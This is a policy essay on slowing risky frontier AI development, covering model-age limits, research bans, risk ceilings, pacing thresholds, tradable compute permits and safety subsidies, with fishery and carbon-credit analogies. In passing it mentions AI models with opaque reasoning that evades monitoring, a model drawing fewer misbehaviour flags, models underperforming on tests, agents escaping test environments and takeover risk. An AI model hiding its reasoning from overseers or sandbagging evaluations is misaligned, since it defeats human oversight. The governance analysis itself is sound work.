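The AI Futures Project's third option would let developers use a model for AI R&D only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version for itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help develop later ones, although safety work is exempt. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

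How far behind these waits would leave a developer depends on how fast models are improving. The Institute for Progress cites data suggesting that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. The table shows the longest task the newest permitted model could complete, as a share of the longest the newest model could complete, at that rate and at a faster one.

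| Waiting period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 96% | 92% |
| 90 days | 75% | 60% |
| 9 months | 41% | 21% |

Task length is only a loose measure of usefulness for research, and developers don't finish a new model every day. But the table illustrates why the AI Futures Project likes this option, which burdens developers more when progress is faster and therefore riskier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should also find the option easier to accept, because they expect it to make little difference.

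The easiest response is to get more out of the permitted model. A developer could run more copies of it, let it reason for longer or give it better software tools. It would also have a reason to finish strong models as early as possible, because the nine months begin when training ends. If the rule covered only the developer's own staff, the developer could hire a contractor to do the research with the newest public model. An exemption for safety research would tempt developers to relabel other work as safety research, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemption if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

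This rule targets automated AI R&D more precisely than minimum shares do. Staff and outside researchers would have nine months to find out whether a model has dangerous goals before the model could help build its successor. Developers would also probably release models to the public before using them for research, instead of keeping the best ones to themselves. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society adapt. But a developer that gains less from keeping a model private might release it sooner, with less testing.

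ChinaTalk also considers a policy with nearly the opposite effect, in which developers test new models for longer before releasing them to the public. That wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, and unless the government also restricted internal use, developers could do research with models that nobody outside the company had seen.

The main weakness of a model-age limit is that somebody has to decide what counts as AI R&D. Designing a new training algorithm clearly does, but it is less clear whether asking a model to fix a bug in software used by both the research and customer service teams does. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a developer could run the forbidden model on compute that nobody monitors. A government would therefore have to account for the developer's compute even though the rule doesn't limit it.

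In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a limit on model age, or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the age limit has more effect in the long run. In August, the AI Futures Project had recommended choosing only one.

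### Bans on research and techniques

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further and forbids some research. It restricts training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and research into better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments should monitor and which they should prohibit. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as their work did not advance general capabilities.

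Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think their limit on training runs would fail without such restrictions. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after five years 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 today.

The easiest way for a company to get around such limits would be to present general research as work on an application. The treaty's inspectors would therefore check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could keep track of many of them. They acknowledge that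 a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

The treaty restricts methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training, whether the resulting models have opaque or readable reasoning. A government more concerned about particular techniques could ban those instead, such as penalising the chain of thought or using looped transformers. Such narrow bans have some precedent. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

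Banning a specific technique discourages its use, but it also encourages developers to find the closest legal substitute. If a government banned looping, a developer could build a model with 200 layers instead of running 100 layers twice. The larger model would need more memory, but it could do about as much reasoning without writing anything down, so the ban wouldn't prevent opaque reasoning. To prevent such substitutions, a regulator could limit how well a model may perform without a chain of thought, whatever its design. But developers would then have a reason to make their models underperform when tested without one.

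### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors with extensive access to each company would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent per company per month.

The group worked backwards to this figure from several guesses. It supposes that three leading companies racing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that race at 75 percent, and supposes that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance per month of causing a takeover, the total risk over 18 months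 is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42 percent

By the same calculation, a 75 percent risk at full speed is about 2.5 percent per company per month.

However, the ceiling is meant to slow the companies down. If the transition took 30 months instead of 18, a steady 1 percent would add up to about 60 percent, and the ceiling would have to be below 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent. A monthly ceiling therefore can't guarantee a particular total unless the government knows how long the dangerous period will last. The group expects the risk to rise over time, so it would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average.

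The AI Futures Project itself calls this level of risk enormously high. A steady risk of 1 percent a month is about 11 percent a year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), in a sketch of how developers could justify releasing a model, treats a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. The AI Futures Project chose its much looser ceiling because it thinks a single country could not get the risk much lower while others kept racing.

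A risk ceiling favours safer methods even when they need more compute. Suppose assessors put a developer's risk at 1.6 percent a month with an opaque design and 0.8 percent with a readable one that needs twice as much compute. A compute cap favours the opaque design. Under a risk ceiling of 1 percent, the developer can use the readable design immediately but would have to make the opaque one safer first. The ceiling also gives the developer a reason to stop penalising the chain of thought, monitor its agents more closely and give a specific manager the power to withdraw a dangerous model. Competitors might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's assessed risk.

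These rewards stop once a developer's risk is down to the ceiling. The developer with the readable design is 0.2 percentage points below it and could use that margin to spend less on containment. The ceiling also doesn't account for all of a developer's effects on the wider risk. The AI Futures Project notes that assessments of near-term risk may miss the danger of competitors stealing or distilling a more capable model, and may not reward safety research whose benefits come only years later.

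Developers may find it easier to meet the risk ceiling by persuading the assessors than by making the system safer. If a new model drew fewer misbehaviour flags, as GPT-6 Astra did, its developer would naturally attribute the drop to better behaviour rather than to reasoning that reveals less. The risk score would then depend on whether the assessors agreed.

The result would also depend on how much weight each assessor's estimate received. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 2.4 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.1 percent and the company exceeds the ceiling. If the first two each have a weight of 40 percent and the third 20 percent, the same estimates average 0.84 percent and the company passes.

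Even careful assessors could disagree this much, because there have been no AI takeovers to check their estimates against. They might also define a takeover differently. The AI Futures Project mentions definitions ranging from the point when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centres to the death of more than a billion people. The model-testing organisation METR already publishes independent assessments of AI companies, but the one the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimate of risk. A law with a 1 percent ceiling would therefore require a number that assessors do not yet know how to produce reliably.

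### Waiting until a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress would have the government slow developers only once there was evidence of serious danger. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research into serving customers, developing applications, safety research or defences against AI-enabled attacks. The think tank wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to prepare guidelines in advance, including a plan for moving the resources while keeping companies commercially viable, but it does not claim that the government should encourage such a move now.

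This would move resources in much the same direction as the 70/25/5 split, but only once something had visibly gone wrong or was about to. People who disagree about whether automated research will greatly speed up AI progress could still agree on a threshold, because the sceptics expect nobody to reach it. The Institute for Progress expects that even "paced" automated research could improve AI much faster than companies do today.

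Until a developer reaches the threshold, it has no new reason to avoid risky techniques. If it expects to reach the threshold soon, its easiest response is to do as much hazardous research as possible beforehand, much as Danish farmers stocked up on pesticides before the tax rose. It could also keep its measured activity just below the limit, for example by having staff approve decisions that AI systems have already made in practice.

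The evidence may also leave it unclear whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the legal threshold were a doubling of speed, that range would not settle whether Anthropic had reached it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

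Such uncertainty matters more if progress is fast, because the government could lose months arguing about the threshold. If it lacks good ways to check how companies use their compute, it might also have to respond more bluntly than it planned. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

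The perplexity limits that Jakub Pachocki proposed would make developers wait while safety was uncertain, whereas the Institute for Progress's approach lets them continue. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

### Choosing between simple and risk-based rules

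Simple rules are easier to apply equally. An auditor can measure how much compute a developer uses for its customers, or check when a model finished training, and every developer has to meet the same threshold. The AI Futures Project argues that a government would find it hard to use a rule about compute shares to punish a company it disliked. If a company bribed an official to ignore a breach, investigators could prove the breach more easily than they could prove that someone had biased a risk estimate.

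Amodei's much simpler plan for a waiting period has already raised concern that officials might misuse their power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that the regulator was the plan's single point of failure. He also objected that companies with large legal teams would be able to write the rules meant for them. Assessors who could stop a company based on a disputed estimate would have considerably more discretion than an official who enforces a fixed wait.

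The argument for risk-based rules is that treating all developers the same can be wasteful or dangerous. Under a compute share, a developer with readable models and strong containment would get the same 5 units for capability research as one with neither, so it would get nothing in return for the extra expense. If staff discovered that a model was trying to pass its goals on to its successor, a compute share would only slow the developer down. Under risk-based rules, assessors could refuse to approve further work until the company had withdrawn the model.

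Buhl and colleagues find that neither specific rules nor safety cases are clearly better in general. Specific rules are more consistent and easier to check, but they can lock in outdated practices and give developers no reason to do more than the minimum. Developers can exploit gaps in a rule, while a subjective review may let a weak safety case through. Industry can influence regulators under either system, by lobbying those who write the rules or seeking favours from those who review the cases. Several conditions that favour safety cases seem to hold in AI: there are few leading developers, they know more than the regulators, and nobody can yet specify a reliable set of safety practices. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades.

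Simple rules are crude, but assessors' unreliable risk estimates are a more serious problem for now. A government that had to act soon could start with compute shares or a model-age limit. The AI Futures Project likewise recommends starting with the options that need the least preparation. Meanwhile, assessors could practise on narrower questions, such as whether an agent will escape from a particular test environment. Those predictions can be checked against what happens, unlike estimates of the risk of an AI takeover.

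## Dividing a quota among developers and letting them trade it

Once a government has set a total, such as the compute that the whole industry may use in a year, it can keep that total as one shared limit or divide it among developers. Under a shared limit, every developer uses as much as it can until the total runs out, and then all of them stop. If the government divides the total, it can base the shares on past use, make them equal or auction them. It also has to decide whether developers may sell their shares to each other.

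Fishing regulators have tried most of these arrangements. *The dual impact of ecology and management on social incentives* (Klein, Barbier and Watson, 2017) describes three. Under a total allowable catch, a fishery closes for the season once the whole fleet has landed a certain amount. Under individual quotas, each fisher may catch a fixed share of that amount. If the quotas are transferable, fishers can also sell, trade or lease them. Americans call systems that divide up the catch "catch shares".

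### How a shared limit makes crews race

Suppose ten boats share a limit of 100 tonnes. If one crew stays in port during a storm, the other nine keep fishing, and the fishery may close before that crew has caught much. If each boat has its own 10 tonnes, the cautious crew can catch its fish the following week. *A Safer Catch?* (2022) lists the risks that racing for fish can encourage: fishing in bad weather, overloading vessels and putting off maintenance. Under a shared limit on compute, a developer that paused a training run to investigate a strange result would similarly lose compute to its rivals.

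The best evidence on risk-taking comes from the sablefish fishery off the US West Coast. In 1994, according to KQED's *Study*, the season lasted nine days, so a crew that sat out one stormy day lost a ninth of the season. Catch shares began in 2001. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, estimated how the change affected crews' willingness to start a trip in poor weather, and found that the average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent.

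NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so better boats or equipment might explain part of it. The weather result is more useful to a regulator because it measures a decision that crews make themselves. The fall is too large to dismiss easily, but it comes from a single fishery.

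*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) covers many more fisheries but looks at when fish were caught instead of how dangerous the fishing was. It pairs each of 39 American catch-share fisheries with a similar one that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, and compares how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each pair. Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that crews with catch shares took about a month longer, on average, to land 80 percent of the catch.

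In a few of the 39 fisheries, the season became shorter. These tended to involve cheaper fish in places where crews caught several species. Birkenbach suggests that crews caught the cheap species quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones, for which they also had quotas. A developer with separate allowances for several kinds of work might likewise rush the least profitable kind. If that were safety testing, the regulator would have made things worse.

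Birkenbach calls the Alaskan halibut races of the early 1990s the most famous fishing races. Regulators opened the main fishing grounds for only two or three days a year, and crews went out in almost any weather. Individual quotas replaced the races in 1995, and the season now lasts about eight months. But regulators set the opening dates, so the longer season is partly a change in the rules and is weaker evidence about crews' choices than the sablefish study.

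Critics say that individual shares concentrate quotas in corporations' hands at the expense of small-scale fishers and do nothing to protect fish stocks. Birkenbach notes that the industry did consolidate in New England, and that the Pacific groundfish programme includes measures to prevent consolidation. AI already has very few leading developers, so a government that allowed trading would probably need to limit how many permits one company could hold.

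Individual shares may also make competitors more willing to talk to each other. Klein and colleagues interviewed fishers in nine West Coast communities, and some said transferable quotas had made open communication easier. The interviews were informal, and the researchers used them only to help design a computer model. Still, a developer with a guaranteed allowance would have somewhat less to lose by warning its rivals about a training method that had gone wrong.

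### Why a compute share protects a developer less

Birkenbach's co-author Martin Smith says in Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) that the results could be relevant to a broad range of environmental policy challenges. Compute differs from fish in two ways that matter here.

Individual compute shares would end the race for compute but not the race for customers and investors. A fishing crew that waits a month can still catch its 10 tonnes and sell them, perhaps at a slightly different price. A developer that delays a model by three months for testing keeps its compute, but its customers may have signed contracts with a rival by then. Individual shares would therefore probably reduce risk-taking by much less than 79 percent, even if everything else were the same.

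A fishing quota also limits output, whereas a compute quota limits an input. A fisher with a 10-tonne quota can't legally catch more than 10 tonnes, whatever method they use. But in the earlier worked example, the risky technique turns 25 units of compute into 36 units of effective compute, so a developer with a secure share still has a reason to use it.

The government would also have to let developers wait to use their permits. If permits expired at the end of each year, a developer that stopped work in November to fix its containment would lose its unused permits, and the race would start again on a smaller scale. Letting developers save permits, usually called banking, avoids this. However, a developer that saved 25 permits a year for four years could then use 100 at once, so a government worried about sudden jumps in capability would have to limit how many permits a developer could save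 or use in one year.

### Past use, equal division or an auction

Suppose three developers used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute last year, and the government wants to halve the total to 50. If it divides permits by past use, it gives them 30, 15 and 5. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write this method, known as grandfathering, as

permits = γ × past use

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.5. This lets each developer keep serving a similar share of its customers, so the largest companies are likely to accept it most readily. But it rewards whoever used the most compute, and if developers can guess which year will become the baseline, they have a reason to use as much as possible in that year. It also penalises restraint. If a government used summer 2026 as the baseline, OpenAI would get a smaller allowance because it had paused its largest training run.

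Equal division would give each of the three developers about 16.7 permits. The smallest would get more than it had ever used, and the largest would lose almost three quarters of its compute. Bornstein and Bedi object that this would force leading companies to turn away users. Equal division would also reward a company for splitting into several, unless the government counted companies with the same owners as one.

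Another method, benchmarking, is the most common way of giving out free permits in emissions trading. Each company gets permits equal to its output multiplied by a standard rate of pollution per unit, so a steelmaker that pollutes less than the standard for each tonne has permits left over to sell. The formula also includes a factor for each company, which the government can lower as a penalty for past violations. In principle, a government could also lower the factor for AI developers that use risky techniques.

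An auction needs no baseline, and the money goes to the public instead of the developers. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits because they expect companies that have to buy permits to move abroad. An auction also gives permits to whoever will pay most, and a developer may be able to pay more because its technique is riskier. Free permits lead to the same result if developers can trade them.

### How trade favours the risky technique

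The smooth-reward example, again in millions of euros, shows how this happens. Two developers each have 25 permits. Each permit allows one unit of compute, which costs another 10 to buy. The first developer uses the safe technique, because at 25 units the risky one would add only 200 to its profit, less than the expected loss of 300. The second uses the risky technique, because it would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage from an accident and so counts an expected loss of only 150.

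With K units, one more unit adds about 100/√K to the safe developer's revenue and 120/√K to the risky developer's. At 25 units, these are 20 and 24. After paying 10 for the compute, the safe developer values an extra permit at 10 and the risky developer values it at 14, so both gain if the safe developer sells. They stop trading after t permits, when an extra unit is worth the same to each:

120/√(25 + t) = 100/√(25 − t)

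This gives t ≈ 4.5. The risky developer ends up with about 29.5 permits and the safe one with 20.5, at a price of about 12.1 per permit. If the government had auctioned all 50 permits, the split would have been the same, but the government would have collected about 605.

Total compute is still 50 units, but the risky technique now uses 59 percent of it instead of half. Together, the developers earn about 9 more than before. Suppose the risky technique's expected harm to everyone else was 2,700 before the trade, as in the earlier accident example, and grows in proportion to the compute it uses. The trade would then add about 490 to it. The developers ignore this added harm when they agree on a price, so a trade that benefits both of them can be very bad for society.

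A regulator could allow trade but demand more permits for each unit of compute that uses the risky technique. If it demands m permits per unit, the risky developer's 25 permits cover 25/m units, and one more permit is worth

(24√m − 10)/m

to it. The safe developer still values a permit at 10.

| Permits per unit of risky compute | Compute covered by 25 permits | Value of one more permit to the risky developer |
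|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 units | 14.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 units | about 12.0 |
| 3 | about 8.3 units | about 10.5 |
| 3.5 | about 7.1 units | about 10.0 |

The risky developer would therefore have to surrender about 3.5 permits per unit of compute before trade stopped favouring it. The ratio must be this high because a developer with less compute gains more from each extra unit. A regulator that considered only the technique's efficiency might set the ratio at 1.44, and the risky developer would still acquire permits through trade.

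This calculation assumes that the developer can't change its technique, perhaps because it has already trained its model for the year. If it can change, a much lower ratio is enough. At about 1.2 permits per unit, this developer would earn more by switching to the safe technique, and at about 1.9 it would switch even if it bore none of the cost of an accident. A modest ratio announced before developers choose their next designs could therefore do more good than a severe one imposed afterwards. Either way, the regulator has to know which developers use the risky technique.

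Banning trade altogether could also cause harm. In the threshold example, a customer pays 1,000 for 30 units of effective compute. Without trade, a developer with 25 permits can win the contract only by using the risky technique. With trade, it could buy five permits from a safe developer with a smooth reward for about 12.4 each and keep about 638 using the safe technique. The risky technique would leave it with about 543 after the expected loss of 300, even if it sold its spare permits at the same price, so it would choose the safe one. A regulator could keep this benefit by letting developers buy permits only for compute that doesn't use the risky technique.

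### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario that describes Plan A, countries cap their production of robots and compute, auction permits and let companies trade them freely. Governments pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permit for a single robot costs about $200,000 in 2032. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes these details.

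The cap would still allow very fast growth, in keeping with Plan A's preference for letting compute grow. The scenario allows production of robots and compute to grow fourfold each year. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year, which would still allow a 32-fold increase in five years.

Growiec and colleagues consider the permits equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. They think the permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because a company has to buy one before it builds anything. The public would receive the revenue, but a narrow group would still own the compute and robots.

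A permit to build a data centre doesn't depend on what the developer will do there, so this market would have the same bias as the one in the example. Plan A relies on other rules to control dangerous techniques. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that nearly all AI chips would be in data centres that both the United States and China could audit, and that the two countries would limit how capable models could be. If auditors could reliably keep a technique out of those data centres, developers couldn't bid more for a permit because they planned to use it. The bias would remain for techniques that were legal but riskier than the alternatives.

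The dividend could also create pressure to loosen the cap. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan links the dividend to compute, and the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. This money gives the public a strong reason to support the agreement. But if the dividend grows with compute, voters also have a reason to oppose a government that wants to slow compute growth for safety.

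Companies might also turn to hardware that doesn't need a permit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to them, redesign them so nobody could use them to train AI, or both.

### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. They propose that a government give large AI companies free annual allowances of electrical power for inference on customers' requests. Companies could trade or bank the allowances, and would pay heavy penalties for using more power than their allowances covered. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computation would damage research.

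Under the proposal, allowances would be set by benchmarking. The number of FLOP a company uses would be multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. If a company used 100 units of FLOP and the benchmark were 1 unit of power for each, it would get 100 allowances, each covering 1 unit of power. A company that needed only 0.8 units of power per unit of FLOP could do the same work and sell 20 allowances, or use them all to do 125 units of work. A company that needed 1.25 units of power could do only 80 units of work without buying more allowances.

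Bornstein and Bedi also prove, within a simple model, that such a market reduces computation. A company loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance when it uses x FLOP, and pays a for each FLOP. Without the market, its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

With the market, a company that uses one more FLOP also gives up the chance to sell that FLOP's allowance at price b, so a becomes a + b and x falls. For example, if k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company halves its computation.

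The proof treats each company's number of allowances as fixed, but under the benchmarking formula a company that uses more FLOP gets more allowances. If extra computation this year brings more allowances next year, the company gets back part of what it gave up, and total computation may fall by less than the model predicts or even rise. The government could prevent this by fixing the total number of allowances and scaling each company's share to fit.

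The system could also encourage the wrong techniques. A developer whose models wrote out less of their reasoning could sell the allowances it no longer needed, in effect earning money by making its models harder to monitor. Because the allowances cover only inference for customers, the developer could also train larger models or use more AI for its own research without needing more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi argue that their system would help safety indirectly, because a few companies would no longer control all the most advanced AI. More competitors would reduce that concentration of power but could also intensify the race for customers, and the model doesn't include either effect.

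## Paying companies to use safer techniques

A government can pay developers to use a safer technique instead of banning the risky one. In the smooth-reward example, a developer capped at 25 units of compute earns €750 million with the safe technique and €950 million with the risky one. If the developer bears none of the cost of an accident, the subsidy must be at least €200 million to make up for the lost profit. Without the cap, the gap would be €440 million, so a cap can reduce the subsidy needed.

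The right payment depends on facts that the developer knows better than the government, and every developer has a reason to overstate how much it would need to switch. A developer that expects to lose 150 from accidents needs only a little over 50. One that expects to lose 300 already prefers the safe technique, so a payment wouldn't change its choice. If the risky technique doubled effective compute instead of multiplying it by 1.44, a developer that ignored accidents would need about 414.

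Suppose the government offers 200 to each of four developers, two of which would have used the safe technique anyway. It pays 800 to change two decisions. That could still be good value, because in the earlier accident example each risky choice imposed an expected loss of 2,700 on everyone else.

### What the government has to observe

| Form of payment | What the government must observe first | Who bears the risk of error |
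|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for the extra cost | Which technique the developer used and what the safer one cost it | The government, which may pay for a change that never happened |
| Compensation for idle capacity | That chips are idle and that the developer would otherwise have used them | The government, if the developer exaggerated its plans |
| Prize | A result on a test announced in advance | Developers, for failed attempts; the government, for a bad test |
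| Purchase contract | The technique behind the model it is buying | The developer, if its model fails to qualify; the government, if it approves the wrong one |
| Tax on the risky technique | Who uses the technique and how much | A developer taxed by mistake, or the public if use goes undetected |

A subsidy of 200 works only if the government can tell which technique a developer uses. Suppose auditors detect the risky technique half the time, and a developer they catch loses the subsidy but pays no fine. A developer using the risky technique then earns 950 plus half the subsidy on average, while one using the safer technique earns 750 plus the full subsidy. The subsidy would have to be 400 for the two to earn the same.

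The government must also choose between paying a fixed sum and paying per unit of compute. For a developer capped at 25 units, a subsidy of 8 per unit comes to 200, the same as the fixed sum. Without a cap, the per-unit subsidy would cut the safe developer's net price of compute from 10 to 2, and the developer would buy 2,500 units instead of 100. A subsidy meant to improve technique would therefore fund a 25-fold increase in compute.

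A tax of 200 on the risky technique gives this developer the same reason to switch as a subsidy of 200, but leaves it with 750 instead of 950. The tax needs no public money and doesn't strengthen one developer against its rivals. In Jensen and colleagues' model, strengthening one developer can make its rivals less careful. But a tax is harder to enforce, because a developer has to provide evidence to get a subsidy but will keep quiet to avoid a tax.

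Compensating a developer for idle capacity can keep it in business, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to choose the safe technique. Suppose a developer has a contract for 100 units of compute that it can't cancel, and a cap then limits it to 25. With the safe technique, it earns 1,000 and owes 1,000. A payment of 750 for the 75 idle units would keep it in business, but the risky technique would still earn it 200 more, because it receives the 750 either way. The government would have to make the compensation depend on the technique as well. It would also have to exclude capacity ordered after it announced the scheme, or developers could order chips just to be paid for switching them off.

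A prize could reward a discovery, such as a readable design that performs as well as an opaque one on the same compute. Developers would pay for their own failed attempts. A prize of 600 is worth 200 on average to a developer with a one in three chance of winning, though a small company may be unable to afford the attempt. If only the first to succeed gets the money, the prize starts another race, so it would be safer to pay everyone who meets the standard by a set date. Winning a prize for a readable design doesn't commit a company to using it.

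A purchase contract can require that commitment, at least for the model the government buys. The developer could still use an opaque model for its other customers and its own research. If the condition covers the whole company, the contract has to be profitable enough to make up for the profit the developer gives up elsewhere. A contract's performance requirements can also make the condition impossible to meet. In the threshold example, the capped developer can deliver what the customer wants only with the risky technique, so if the contract banned that technique, nobody under the cap could fulfil it.

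### Comparing fines, audits and subsidies

Nobody seems to have tested payments like these on AI companies, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares several policies in a mathematical model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. In the main version, the businesses bear the cost of such accidents and the provider doesn't. Both the provider and the businesses can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

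The provider invests first, and its training helps every agency, though less effectively than training on an agency's own data. It then negotiates its fees, and each agency decides how much safety training to add. An agency adds whatever is needed to reach the level

k = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b measures how expensive a lack of safety training is, λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of training, A is how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, k doubles when higher fines quadruple b or when a subsidy cuts λ to a quarter of its original value. The two policies therefore have the same effect on safety, as long as the agencies pay for some of the training themselves. Fines reduce the companies' profits, while subsidies cost the government money.

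Auditing the provider can fail to improve safety, because the agencies may respond by adding less safety themselves. Suppose the agencies want a safety level of 100 and the provider's training supplies 60, so each agency adds 40. If an auditor makes the provider supply 80, each agency adds only 20 and the total is still 100. The requirement improves safety only if it makes the provider supply more than 100. Auditing the agencies' finished systems avoids this problem, because any minimum above 100 raises the total. However, Tsoy warns that very strict requirements could drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies not to use the model.

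The case for subsidising the provider is that it may invest too little even from the industry's point of view. Its training benefits every agency, but the fees it negotiates cover only part of that benefit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but ordinary bargaining doesn't lead them to do so. A government could tax the companies and give the money to the provider.

The model leaves out most of what matters for risky techniques. It covers minor, frequent errors rather than catastrophes, and it assumes that audits work perfectly. It also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful, but in the worked example the safe technique costs the developer a sixth of its revenue. The finding that fines and subsidies can be equivalent helps in thinking about the size of a payment, but a regulator can't use it to estimate what a real developer would do.

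### How factories were paid to destroy their waste

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is an instructive example of a payment for safer production that failed. Projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emissions targets. Each credit was supposed to represent a reduction that would not have happened otherwise. If it didn't, the buyer could emit an extra tonne with no additional reduction elsewhere to offset it.

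Some of the largest projects were at factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also used to make plastics such as Teflon. The process also creates a waste gas, HFC-23, usually 1.5 to 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries had been releasing it into the air, although most producers in rich countries had already chosen to destroy theirs.

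At a waste rate of 3 percent, a kilogram of HCFC-22 brought in 0.351 credits, worth €3.51 at €10 a credit. Destroying the waste cost about €0.09. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60, so a factory could earn more than twice as much from its waste as from its product.

Wara (*Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, 2007) argued that the global carbon market was doing little to make developing countries' energy cleaner, because almost 30 percent of its credits came from destroying HFC-23. He told Marketplace (*Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak*, 2007) that buyers were spending heavily on this one industry. The 19 factories that took part expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year.

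The CDM's board knew that factories might make extra gas to destroy it, so it set three limits. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part. Each could earn credits only on HCFC-22 production up to its highest annual output in the baseline years. The waste rate used to calculate credits could not exceed 3 percent or the factory's own lowest rate in those years, whichever was lower. The chemical company DuPont had argued for a limit based on the world's best practice, about 1.3 percent, but the factories said they could not match it.

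These limits gave factories a reason to produce a lot and to do so wastefully while the baseline was being set. At factories with several years of data, production rose by about 50 percent from 2002 to 2004, compared with the 33 percent analysts had predicted for the industry in developing countries. The production figures don't show whether some of these factories were inflating their baselines or meeting strong demand.

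The evidence on what happened once the credits began is stronger. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to change the rules, analysed 163 monitoring reports. Eleven factories kept their waste rates exactly at or just above the maximum that earned credits, although rates had varied much more before. Two factories had periods when they could earn no credits because they had already reached their annual production limits. Their waste rates were much lower in those periods, in one case only 1.1 percent.

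A factory can lower its waste rate by adjusting the conditions of the chemical reaction, and normally has a reason to, because waste uses up materials. The credits reversed that incentive. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a waste rate of 3 percent instead of 1.1 percent produces 190 more tonnes of HFC-23, worth about €22 million in credits.

Factories also adjusted production to the crediting rules. One made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned no credits, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

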